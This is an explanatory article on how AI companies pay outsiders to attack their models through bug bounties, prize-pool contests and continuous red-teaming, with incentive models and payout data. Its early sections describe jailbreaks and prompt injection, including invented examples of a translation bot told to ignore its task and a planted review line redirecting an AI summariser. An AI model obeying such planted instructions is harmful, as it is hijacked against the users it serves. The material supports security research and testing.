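# Prize-pool bug bounties for AI systems, compared with traditional bug bounties and continuous red-teaming

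## Three ways of paying people to attack an AI system

AI companies pay outsiders to attack their systems so that they can learn of weaknesses before someone exploits them. Three arrangements have become common. In a bug bounty, the company pays a stated price for each valid report of a flaw. In a prize competition, attackers compete during a set period for a fixed sum, the prize pool, and published rules determine how it is divided. In continuous red-teaming, people or programs attack the system throughout development and after release, and the company pays for the work whether or not an attack succeeds.

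Bug bounties were first developed for ordinary software, which makes comparison difficult. If a bounty on a web browser and a contest on a chatbot give different results, the cause may be the payment rule or a difference in how browsers and chatbots can be broken. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what a chatbot is and how people attack it.

### Models, agents and the attacks on them

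A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues whatever text it receives. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. The company that deploys it usually puts its own instructions before the user's message, and training and filters further limit what the model will produce.

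An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run a search, make a payment or change a file. Agents also take in a lot of text that their users didn't write. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026) lists emails, web pages, chat messages and files among the inputs of Beam, a model from Reflection AI.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. For example, a homework helper might be forbidden to finish a student's entire assignment. This harmless example comes from the rules of the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a contest that the AI security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with sponsors including the UK's AI Security Institute. In a hypothetical jailbreak, the student could present the assignment as a sample answer for a textbook. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a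 wide range of forbidden questions, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

Prompt injection means giving an AI system instructions that override those it should follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types these instructions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest whose first challenge was a bot whose only job was to translate English sentences into Spanish. Instead of a sentence to translate, the attacker entered an instruction to ignore the translation task and output a fixed phrase. The injection worked if the bot output that phrase. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap a good deal, and the paper groups both under "prompt hacking".

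Indirect prompt injection hides the instructions in content that the system reads. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) gives a web page and a forum post as typical hiding places. In another invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's reviews, and one reviewer has planted a line telling any AI reader to end its summary with the word "marmalade". The agent does so. The user is the victim here, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. NIST, the American standards institute, also calls this "agent hijacking", a name that is easier to understand if the planted line tells the agent to make a bank transfer instead.

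CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red-teaming" to Cold War military simulations in which red stood for the enemy. Security professionals adopted it for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. In AI, the term often means little more than typing prompts at a model. CSET objects to this narrow usage because an attacker can also steal a model or tamper with its training data.

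### A flaw in software and a failure in a model

A software flaw is a departure from specified behaviour. A login page that accepts a wrong password is clearly faulty, and an engineer at the company can usually reproduce the fault by following the researcher's written steps. Some faults are intermittent, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations.

Model failures are harder to reproduce and harder to judge. A model chooses each word partly at random, so the same input can produce a forbidden answer on one run and a refusal on the next. No specification determines which answers are failures, so someone has to compare the output with a policy written in ordinary language. A vague or half-useful answer to a forbidden question might or might not count as a violation.

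Schulhoff and colleagues designed their contest to avoid both problems. They re-ran each submission with the model at its most deterministic settings, and they made the goal an exact phrase or a hidden key that a program could check for. This made scoring clear-cut, but the contest differed somewhat from ordinary use, where the randomness usually stays on and harm has no fixed wording.

When chance affects an attack's outcome, whether the model counts as broken depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both the attack success rate, which is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the break rate, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In cyber offence, influence operations,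 general harmful content and indirect prompt injection, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a successful attack in most scenarios.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if *p* were 1%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 87%. A model that resists 99% of attacks can therefore still fail against most attackers who try hundreds of times. The formula is only a rough guide to Shade's results, because Shade tries different approaches as it searches, so its attempts are not independent.

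Besides its models, an AI company has servers, accounts and payment pages, which can fail in the same ways as any other company's. OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty as well as a Security Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The payment rule and the kind of target can therefore vary independently, even within one company.

### Who pays, for what and until when

Four questions separate the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment? | Who bears the cost of a fruitless search? | Is total spending capped? | When does testing stop? |
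|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | A valid report | The searcher | No, it grows with the number of valid reports | When the company closes the programme |
| Prize competition | A rank or share under the contest's rules | The searcher | Yes, at the size of the pool | On the end date |
| Continuous red-teaming | Work done, in hours or computing | The company | Only by the budget for each period | No fixed end; it continues after release |

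*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) defines a bug bounty as a programme in which a firm rewards external participants for discovering bugs in its systems, to improve security. Google, whose programmes the paper studies, publishes a table of maximum rewards by type of flaw and severity of impact. Its reviewers then set the actual amount, with bonuses and penalties for such things as the quality of the report. OpenAI will now pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. But a researcher who finds nothing earns nothing, even after a month of searching. The company cannot know in advance what a year of bounties will cost. It can limit the cost only by lowering the rewards or narrowing the scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw for which it will pay.

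A small contest run by Microsoft is a clear example of a prize competition. *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) set an end date of 20 January 2025, though Microsoft reserved the right to extend the contest if too few teams had solved enough of the levels. The prize pool was $10,000, with $4,000 for the top team and $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the next three. Microsoft would pay the same total whether those teams found ten working attacks or ten thousand. The fifth team would get no prize money even if its attacks worked, so entrants to a ranked contest bear the risk that others do better as well as the risk of finding nothing.

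Continuous red-teaming shifts the risk to the company, which pays for testers' time even when they find no successful attack. Reflection's outside testing of Beam included 1,000 hours with Handshake and 500 with Mercor, two firms that supply skilled contractors. The testing ran throughout development, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* records that failures from earlier rounds were used to train the model.

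The attacker can also be a program, in which case the company is buying computation. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to find prompt injection weaknesses. OpenAI has used its attacks in training every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so this form of continuous red-teaming involves no outsiders.

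A bug bounty may also run for years, so testing needs more than the lack of an end date to count as "continuous" here. A continuous red team is paid even during periods when it finds nothing, while a bounty hunter is not. The red team can also work on unfinished versions of a product, which a bounty hunter normally sees only once it is on sale.

Companies combine these arrangements. OpenAI helped sponsor Gray Swan's 2025 contest, runs GPT-Red, and offers bug bounties. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that the company also plans a "security sprint" with outside researchers, though the name doesn't make clear how they will be paid.

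### Names and types

Software bounties go back at least to 1995, when Netscape offered rewards for bugs in a test version of its web browser. Large technology firms later made them routine. Wang and colleagues record that Google left the amounts in its main programme substantially unchanged from 2013 until July 2024. Large public contests against language models appeared in 2023. HackAPrompt, the contest with the translation bot, offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 participants. That August, the White House co-hosted what CSET calls the "first-ever" generative AI red-team competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where attendees tested eight models. By September 2024, hackers could earn money for jailbreaks specifically. Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* invited them to Gray Swan's arena to break a model and claim a "share of the $40,000 in bounties".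 The word "bounties" was already being used loosely, since a share of a fixed sum is a share of a prize pool.

OpenAI's biology programme is harder to classify. Its GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty began as a first-finder prize, a single reward for the first person to achieve a stated result. It offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated a predefined biosafety challenge, and testing was due to end on 27 July 2026. By the four questions, it was not a bug bounty, because one result triggered payment, the main prize set the likely cost, and testing had an end date. It was not quite a prize competition either, because there was no pool to divide.

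On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it was turning the scheme into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* correctly distinguishes the programme from traditional bug bounties by its target, a model's safety behaviour rather than a software vulnerability. The payment rule is harder to classify, because the announcement sets a reward for "a universal jailbreak" but gives no rule for a second finder. The programme is now a bug bounty with a very narrow scope if OpenAI would pay for each new jailbreak, or a first-finder prize without a deadline if it would pay only for the first. It isn't continuous red-teaming in either case, because OpenAI offers nothing for the hours of an applicant who searches and fails.

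Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Black, is a prize competition because it offers a fixed sum and runs for only three weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* from Reflection, a co-sponsor, misleadingly calls it a "public bug bounty", while Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises a "$300K Challenge" and a "largest-ever prize pool". Kahn reports four sponsors, $300,000 in prizes and new attack scenarios each week through 2 November. In a bug bounty, a sponsor would expect the total payout to rise with every successful attack, but here the pool limits it.

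A single programme can also combine several payment rules. For its 2025 contest, Gray Swan split $171,800 five ways. The largest part, $86,000, was for leaderboards that ranked participants by their number of breaks, a break being one attack that the judges accept as successful. Another $45,000 was to be shared in proportion to breaks, so each break was worth less as the total rose. In Gray Swan's example, $15,000 spread over 3,000 breaks pays $5 per break. A further $25,800 was for first-finder prizes of $300, given to the first person to break a particular model on every target behaviour in one wave of the contest. Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless request.

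The last $5,000 was for newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 people to make a first successful break. This was close to a bug bounty within a prize competition, since the reward was fixed in advance and paid on success, but it closed after 50 claims. The contest as a whole still had a maximum payout and a closing date, which the sponsors needed to know. Participants could choose among five sets of incentives.

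## How the payment rule directs effort

An attacker deciding whether to spend another evening on a model weighs the likely pay against the cost. Suppose she already has *b* successful attacks, the other attackers have *R* in total, and her time and tools have cost her *c*. Her earnings and her gain from one more success depend on the payment rule.

| Rule | Her payoff | Gain from one more success | What it rewards |
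|---|---|---|---|
| Price *r* for each finding | *r*·*b* − *c* | *r* | Volume, or severity if *r* rises with it |
| Share of a pool *P* | *P*·*b*/(*b* + *R*) − *c* | *P*·*R*/(*b* + *R*)² | Volume compared with other people's |
| First-finder prize *V* | *V* × (chance of being first) − *c* | *V* for the first finder, then nothing | Speed |
| Wage *w* for *h* hours | *w*·*h* − *c* | Nothing | Patience |

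If a participant makes *b* breaks and everyone else makes *R*, the total is *B* = *b* + *R* and her share of the pool *P* is *P*·*b*/(*b* + *R*). Her gain from one more break is the derivative of this share with respect to *b*. By the quotient rule, it is *P*·[(*b* + *R*) − *b*]/(*b* + *R*)², or *P*·*R*/(*b* + *R*)². This equals the payment per break, *P*/*B*, multiplied by the fraction of breaks that other people made, *R*/*B*.

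In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks earn $5 each. Someone with 30 of those breaks would gain about $4.95 from another. Someone with 1,500 would gain only $2.50, because each new break lowers the value of her earlier ones. An attacker with no rivals would have no reason to look for a second break, since her first would already have won the whole pool.

A pool also limits how much attackers search. Suppose *n* equally skilled attackers share a pool of *P* dollars, and each break takes *k* dollars' worth of time. Each attacker continues until another break would earn only *k*, so together they find *P*(*n* − 1)/(*nk*) breaks, or about *P*/*k* for a large crowd. A $15,000 pool would therefore draw about 3,000 breaks if each took $5 of effort, and about 15,000 if each took $1. Under a bounty of $5 per finding, attackers whose breaks cost $1 each would continue until they ran out of flaws.

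A tester paid a wage has no direct reason to find anything, so the employer has to rely on supervision, professional pride or the hope of another contract. But the tester can spend a week on an approach that will probably fail, which someone paid by results would do only for a large reward.

### Five incentives in one contest

Each of the five parts of the $171,800 that Gray Swan offered in its 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge favoured a different kind of effort.

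| Prize | Total | How participants earned it | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Most breaks: $10,500 in each of waves 1 and 2 (top 40), $20,000 in wave 3 (top 60), $45,000 overall (top 100) | Breadth and persistence |
| Proportional shares | $45,000 | $15,000 for waves 1 and 2 together, and $15,000 for each of waves 3 and 4 | Volume |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a given model on every behaviour in a wave | Speed and completeness |
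| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused | Attention to the opposite error |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new users to make a break | Joining early |

About 76% of the money depended on how many breaks a participant made. But each participant could score only once for any combination of model and behaviour, so scoring more meant covering more models or more behaviours. At $300 per model, the $6,300 to $6,600 available for first breaks in each wave implies 21 or 22 models. With nine target behaviours, the number in Gray Swan's example, one person could make at most 198 scoring breaks in a wave. An attack that transferred, meaning it also worked on models other than the one it was developed on, could score up to 22 times.

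Under the prize rules, participants did not earn more for a more harmful break. Tricking an agent into an unauthorised transaction counted the same as getting a homework helper to finish an assignment. A participant who wanted to earn as much as possible would start with the easiest behaviours, whatever their importance.

The proportional shares covered only the first 15,000 breaks, so the rate could fall from $5 per break at 3,000 breaks to $1 at 15,000. The minimum payout was $100, and smaller sums carried over to future competitions. Someone who earned money only from shares would need 20 breaks to reach the minimum at the $5 rate, but 100 at the $1 rate. The newcomer prize alone met the minimum.

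On a leaderboard, another break earns a participant money only if it moves her up a place or protects her from someone close behind. The first-break prizes paid nothing to a person who broke a model on only eight of nine behaviours, which gave fast participants a reason to attempt the hard behaviours too. A developer can prevent many breaks by making a model refuse more requests, and only the over-refusal prizes gave participants an incentive to report the harmless requests that the model then refused.

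HackAPrompt 2.0, which OpenAI sponsored, offered $30,000 for successful jailbreaks, $30,000 for the most unusual or funniest ones, and $40,000 for the shortest, according to *NEW*, Yanni's newsletter post launching the contest. The shortest successful prompt earned its author a "card" worth $500, and anyone who submitted a shorter one could take the card and the cash.

A jailbreak's length has little to do with the harm it can cause. A criminal doesn't care whether a working jailbreak takes ten words or ten pages, and a long conversation that wears down a model's refusals could be a more serious weakness than a short trick. The rule does have practical advantages, since a program can measure length exactly and a short prompt may make it easier to see which words matter. But it pays people to trim attacks that already work when they could be looking for new ones. It can also delay submissions,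 because someone with a very short prompt might wait until just before the deadline so that nobody has time to beat it, whereas a first-finder prize encourages people to submit at once.

### One flaw and many searchers

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a first-finder prize. A sponsor invites *n* people to look for one object, such as a software vulnerability. Each person knows her own search cost but not the others', and decides whether to search. A searcher finds the object with probability *q*. If several find it, the sponsor gives the prize *V* to one of them at random.

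In equilibrium, everyone whose cost is below some threshold *t* searches and everyone else stays out. For a person exactly at the threshold, the cost equals the expected reward:

*t* = *V* × [1 − (1 − *qF*(*t*))ⁿ] / [*nF*(*t*)]

Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that a person's cost is at most *t*. The top of the fraction is the probability that somebody finds the object, and the bottom is the expected number of searchers. All searchers are equally likely to win, so the fraction is each one's chance of winning.

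Each searcher's expected reward falls quickly as more people join. Suppose *q* is 5%, an invented figure, and *V* is $25,000, the size of OpenAI's original biology prize. A lone searcher expects $1,250. With 20 searchers, each expects about $802, and with 100, about $249. Someone whose time costs $500 would join a group of 20 but not a group of 100. The sponsor still does better with 100 searchers if they all take part, because the chance that somebody succeeds is over 99%, compared with 64% for 20.

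Not everyone who is invited may take part, and inviting more people can lower the chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, a search always succeeds, but most people's search costs are close to the full value of the prize. Increasing the number of invited people from two to four lowers the chance that anyone finds the object from 31.1% to 29.2%, because a slightly smaller expected reward deters many potential searchers. With six people, the chance rises to 29.9%.

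This effect is small, and both of the paper's examples of it assume that anyone who searches will succeed. Gersbach and colleagues also prove that if the object is hard enough to find, a larger crowd always helps, under a mild condition on costs. So a sponsor has little reason on these grounds to keep people out when the target is difficult, such as a universal jailbreak.

Even an unlimited crowd may fail to find the object if searching costs everyone something. In a numerical example with a prize of 1, a 50% chance that each searcher finds the object, and costs spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25, the chance of success rises from 48% with ten people to 79% with a thousand, but never exceeds about 80%. If some people have costs near zero, perhaps because they enjoy the work, the chance approaches 100% as the crowd grows. Hobbyists therefore matter out of proportion to their number in this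 model.

Salaried experts can also discourage outsiders. Gersbach and colleagues add to their model an expert who always searches and competes for the same prize. The other participants then expect to win less and some drop out, so a mediocre expert can lower the overall chance of success. A company that combines an internal red team with a prize faces a similar problem if outsiders believe the team has already found all the easy flaws.

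Dividing the prize reduces participation as well. A searcher who finds the object always has a chance at the first prize, but she can win the second only if somebody else also finds it, so money moved to the second prize is worth less to her. A single prize attracts the most searchers and gives the highest chance of success, while equal prizes for every rank attract the fewest searchers.

The sponsor might still prefer to divide the prize money. In an example with two possible searchers, the object is worth 2 to the sponsor and the prize money totals 1. A single prize gives an 89% chance of success and an expected net gain of 0.89 for the sponsor. Splitting the money into prizes of 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the chance to 84% but raises the expected net gain to 0.96, because the sponsor often keeps the second prize. However, if the sponsor can choose the total freely, a smaller single prize does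 just as well. The argument also doesn't apply to a proportional pool, which pays out in full after even one break.

### Reputation as part of the pay

Participants can also earn rewards other than cash. Gray Swan offered the ten participants with the most breaks fast-tracked job interviews with the company and with the UK's AI Security Institute. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) includes such benefits in a model of a software bug bounty.

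The model describes a race. Ethical hackers look for a severe flaw to report, and criminals look for the same flaw to exploit. Only the first to find it gains anything, since bounty programmes pay the first valid reporter and an exploited flaw usually alerts the company. Each ethical hacker's effort is proportional to the bounty plus the value of the recognition, and falls as the number of rivals rises. The company sets the bounty in advance, knowing how the hackers will respond. Its best choice for a severe flaw is:

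*r* = ½[*L* + (*e*/*a*)*G* − *s*] − *e*(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1)/(2*mK*)

*L* is the company's loss if criminals exploit the flaw, *G* is what they would gain, and *s* is the value of recognition to an ethical hacker. There are *n* ethical hackers and *m* criminals, with effort costs *e* and *a* respectively. *K* is the probability that the software still contains a severe flaw at release.

The company should therefore offer more when a breach would cost it more or earn criminals more. It can offer 50 cents less for each extra dollar that recognition is worth to a hacker. She values a dollar of recognition as much as a dollar of cash, so her total reward still rises by 50 cents and she works harder. The company also has to spend money to provide recognition, such as by handling reports promptly and crediting hackers publicly.

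The 50-cent figure depends on the equations Gal-Or and colleagues chose for effort costs and the chance of winning the race. They say their assumptions are not meant as literal empirical claims, so a company shouldn't use the figure to set its prices. Their more general conclusion that recognition can replace some cash, but not all of it, is easier to accept. They also find that a company running a private programme should invite fewer ethical hackers than the number of criminals it expects, because a larger field reduces each person's effort.

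### When there are many attacks to find

Both models concern a single flaw, but a language model may be open to many different attacks, and a person who finds one can often find several more. This undermines the case for a single prize, which maximises the chance that somebody finds something. If the language model is already very likely to break, the sponsor learns more from the number and variety of attacks than from the first success.

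Suppose ten attacks exist and one skilled person could find each with $1,000 of work. If the sponsor offered a single $25,000 prize to the first finder, she would report one attack and stop. With a bounty of $2,500 per attack, the sponsor could get all ten for the same total. But if the first attack took $10,000 of work and the others followed easily from it, the $2,500 bounty would attract her only if she expected to find at least four. The better rule depends on whether finding the first attack is most of the work, which a sponsor may not know in advance.

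*Crowdsearch* also assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently, but people who attack AI models often use the same published techniques. If those techniques fail for one person, they will probably fail for the next. A hundred similar attackers are therefore less likely to succeed than the 99% in the earlier illustration suggests. And *q* depends on how many attempts the rules allow and what the judges accept, so the sponsor partly determines how hard the search is.

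Ethical hackers and criminals compete to find flaws first. When an ethical hacker is first to find and report a flaw, the danger from that flaw ends, but if many other attacks are available, a criminal can look for another one.

### Prize pools for conventional software

Prize pools are also common outside AI, especially for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Developers often can't easily change these programs after release, so they hold audit contests beforehand, paying people to look for flaws. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) reports that one platform, Code4rena, has run more than 450 of these contests. They typically last three to seven days, according to *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025), which uses data from 352 of them.

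Findings in these contests differ in value, unlike the breaks in Gray Swan's challenge. Under the formula in Code4rena's *Awarding*, each of the *k* people who report a high-severity flaw gets 10 × 0.85ᵏ⁻¹/*k* shares of the pool. For a medium-severity flaw, the formula uses 3 instead of 10. A sole finder of a high-severity flaw gets 10 shares, while three finders get about 2.4 each. The report that the judge selects for publication earns a 30% bonus.

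The platform's sample calculation shows how strongly the payment formula favours rare findings. One participant alone reports a high-severity flaw, and 19 others report a different one. Of the $5,000 awarded, the sole finder receives $4,799 and most of the 19 receive $17 or less. Someone competing under this formula should look where others are unlikely to. In Gray Swan's challenge, by contrast, a break earned the same share however many people had made it.

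The discount for duplicates also helps deter Sybil attacks, in which one person opens several accounts to claim several shares for the same finding. If nobody else has found a high-severity flaw, submitting it from two accounts lowers the cheat's total from 10 shares to 8.5, leaving aside the bonus. But if one other person has found it, submitting it once earns 4.25 shares, while submitting it from two accounts earns about 4.8 in total. The discount therefore deters cheating on the rarest findings, but other checks are needed for common ones.

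Platforms weight severity differently. Cantina awards 10 points for a high-severity finding and 3 for a medium one, with reductions for duplicates. CodeHawks' *Payouts* gives a ratio of 5 to 1. An auditor who could find either one high-severity flaw or four medium ones in a week, all unique, would earn more shares from the medium flaws on Code4rena, which uses the same weights as Cantina (12 against 10), but more from the high-severity flaw on CodeHawks (5 against 4).

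The formulas can award much of a pool to very few people. The audit firm Runtime Verification (2024) reports that one person won more than $500,000 of a $1.1 million pool in a contest on zkSync's code.

In a larger contest, a four-week audit of an Ethereum upgrade called Fusaka, the organisers rated the severity of each flaw by how much of the network it would affect. *SPECA* (2026) lists a prize pool of $2 million and thresholds of more than 50% of the network for critical, 33% for high, 5% for medium and 0.01% for low. Of the 366 submissions, 101 were valid. It is hard to imagine an equally precise scale for the harm done by a chatbot's answer.

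Automated entrants could change what these pools pay for. *Shuttle* (2026) describes an AI auditing system that finished third in a live contest with a $50,000 pool and 896 entrants, not all of them human. The organisers accepted 78 of its 84 findings. The system's developers reported this result and withheld the contest's name, so outsiders can't easily check it. If such systems become common, they will reduce the effort needed to find a flaw and the share each finder receives. Gray Swan avoided this in 2025 by requiring participants to write every attack by hand.

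Pwn2Own, a hacking contest for phones, browsers and other conventional products, pays set prizes instead of shares of a pool. In its rules for the May 2026 event in Berlin, the Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, offered amounts from $20,000 for Red Hat's operating system to $250,000 for Microsoft's Hyper-V Client. A random draw decides who goes first. Each contestant has three ten-minute attempts, so contestants search for vulnerabilities beforehand, and the event mostly tests whether a prepared attack works reliably.

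The draw resembles the random choice among finders in *Crowdsearch*, except that contestants drawn later can also win money. OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) lists payments of $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500 for five successful attacks on Windows 11. The smaller prizes reduce the loss to a contestant who spends months on an attack and then draws a late place. Later rounds pay less cash but earn full points towards the title "Master of Pwn" (Childs, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, 2026), so this recognition doesn't depend on the draw.

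Findings that earn the same cash can also earn different numbers of points. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) records a $20,000 award and four points for a successful attack on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Two teams that broke Anthropic's Claude Code each received $20,000 but only two points, because their attacks relied on already known flaws. The event paid a total of $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, up from $1,078,750 for 28 the year before.

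The Zero Day Initiative paid for attacks on AI products but used a definition of success from conventional software. To win by attacking a coding agent, a contestant had to run unauthorised code outside the agent's set limits. Jailbreaks that did not cross a security boundary did not qualify.

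## Who takes part when rewards rise, and what sorting the reports costs

In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in Tier 0, the systems where a breach would have global impact. It left the rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues used this change to study how bounty hunters respond to money. They counted distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and December 2024. The main programme, including a Cloud programme that split off from it, received 957 bugs from 487 researchers. Two comparison programmes at Google, for abuse and for open-source software, had kept their rewards much the same since 2022 and received 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

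| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average reward | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| Exceptional quality ("high merit") | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 |

Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. For all bugs it is 37/177, or about 0.2, so doubling the average reward was associated with about 20% more bugs. An elasticity above 1 means the number of bugs grew faster than the average reward.

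The Tier 0 elasticity estimate is very imprecise. The paper's averages imply about six such bugs in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4, and even its low end is well above the estimate for all bugs. The interval for high-merit bugs, 0.36 to 5.39, includes values below 1.

The average reward is also an awkward measure of price. Wang and colleagues used the average amount Google paid per bug, which rises when hunters find more valuable bugs, even if the posted rewards stay the same. In the comparison programmes, the average rose by 76% without any major change to the posted rewards.

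Google's monthly spending on these bugs rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. That is nearly three times the new average reward, because Google also paid more for bugs it would probably have received anyway. It may still be a good price if the additional bugs are serious.

### Did the money cause the increase?

Wang and colleagues tested whether higher rewards increased the total number of bugs. They fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at the date of the change. This method, regression discontinuity, assumes that the trend would have continued smoothly without the change. The gap was a rise of about ten bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28, and they don't claim to have proved that higher rewards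 increased the total.

The rise in the total also disappears when bugs in Google's Cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the main programme, are excluded. Google launched the separate Cloud programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. In December it gave a large grant to a few top researchers in the main programme, which drew them away from their usual bug hunting. With only six months of data after the pay increase, the effects of these events are hard to separate from the effect of pay.

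The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Tier 0 and high-merit findings rose even when the Cloud products were excluded, and the gap between the trend lines was statistically significant for Tier 0. The comparison programmes had no significant increase in any type of bug.

The number of people reporting for the first time each month hardly changed, but a small group of newcomers found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Veterans found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, while the share of bugs in Tier 2, a less sensitive group of systems, fell by about half. The veterans had apparently moved to better-paid targets.

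Wang and colleagues suggest that participants are either professionals, who choose their targets partly by pay, or incidental researchers, who come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the effort. A higher reward changes what professionals do but has little effect on incidental researchers. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

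### What bounty hunters say they want

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues surveyed bug hunters, starting in 2019, and interviewed 24 people. In the surveys, 56 hunters listed what affected their participation, and 159 rated the importance of the resulting 54 factors.

Each factor's rank comes from its estimated worth π, which is based on how often people rated it above the others. The chance that a hunter prefers factor *j* to factor *k* is π*ⱼ*/(π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*), so hunters should prefer a factor with twice another's worth in two comparisons out of three. This method doesn't assume that the step from "moderately" to "very" important equals the step from "very" to "extremely" important.

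Bug hunters considered money and the chance to learn the most important benefits. Scope mattered most when they chose between programmes, because hunters look for signs that they will find something. Their biggest complaints were about communication, including slow replies and disputes over how serious a bug was.

Reputation was among hunters' least important motives, which leaves less room for companies to replace cash with recognition, as in Gal-Or and colleagues' model. Hunters may understate how much they care about fame, though, and a good record can lead to better-paid private work. Either way, answering reports promptly would address one of their main complaints.

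There may be no comparable study of rewards in AI prize competitions. Wang and colleagues review earlier work on bounties at Google, Mozilla and the main bounty platforms, but cite none on AI contests. Gray Swan's prize money has grown from $40,000 in 2024 to $300,000 in 2026, but the models and the attacks changed too, so comparing turnout would reveal little about the effect of money. A better test would be to double the prize pool for some waves of a contest while keeping the targets equally hard.

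Higher prizes may also fail to increase effort if people think the target is nearly unbreakable. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks in which larger bonuses worked when people believed extra effort would improve their results.

### Fewer people can attack an agent

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading AI models. In 2024 most targets were chatbots, and the best performer on Gray Swan's platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent may involve setting up a test environment and planting text on a website that the agent will visit, which takes more technical skill.

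About 15,000 people belong to the platform's online community. Fredrikson said membership hadn't fallen but would have without a lot of work to keep people engaged. Membership is a poor measure of the supply of attackers, because someone can stay in a chat group for years without attacking anything. His account is the best available evidence on that supply, but it comes from a company that sells access to attackers.

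Contests with a smaller pool could also lose the hobbyists who matter so much in Gersbach and colleagues' model. If an attack takes a weekend of setup before the enjoyable part, fewer hobbyists will join, and sponsors will depend more on people who expect to be paid.

Training could replace some of them. Fredrikson thinks a non-technical undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan now runs beginners' challenges between its major contests, awards certificates, and invites top performers to work on tests for clients.

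### Deciding who may enter

Some programmes select who can take part. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), people had three weeks to apply before testing began, and OpenAI accepted applicants on a rolling basis. Its successor is a private programme. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards.

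Sponsors have good reason to vet participants when a successful attack would be dangerous. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for biological questions has a tool that could help a criminal, so the sponsor needs to know who that person is. Vetting also lets the sponsor spend more time with each participant and reduces the number of careless reports.

However, selection works only if the sponsor can recognise talent in advance. Requiring a security background might have excluded the Melbourne lawyer. Vetting also shrinks the crowd, and Gersbach and colleagues found that larger crowds generally help when the target is hard. These objections matter less for a bounty on biology jailbreaks than for one on getting a shopping assistant to reveal a discount code.

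In July, GitHub (2026) split its bug bounty into a public tier and a higher-paying, invitation-only "VIP" tier, whose members it selects by their results.

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Valid findings needed to qualify as a VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
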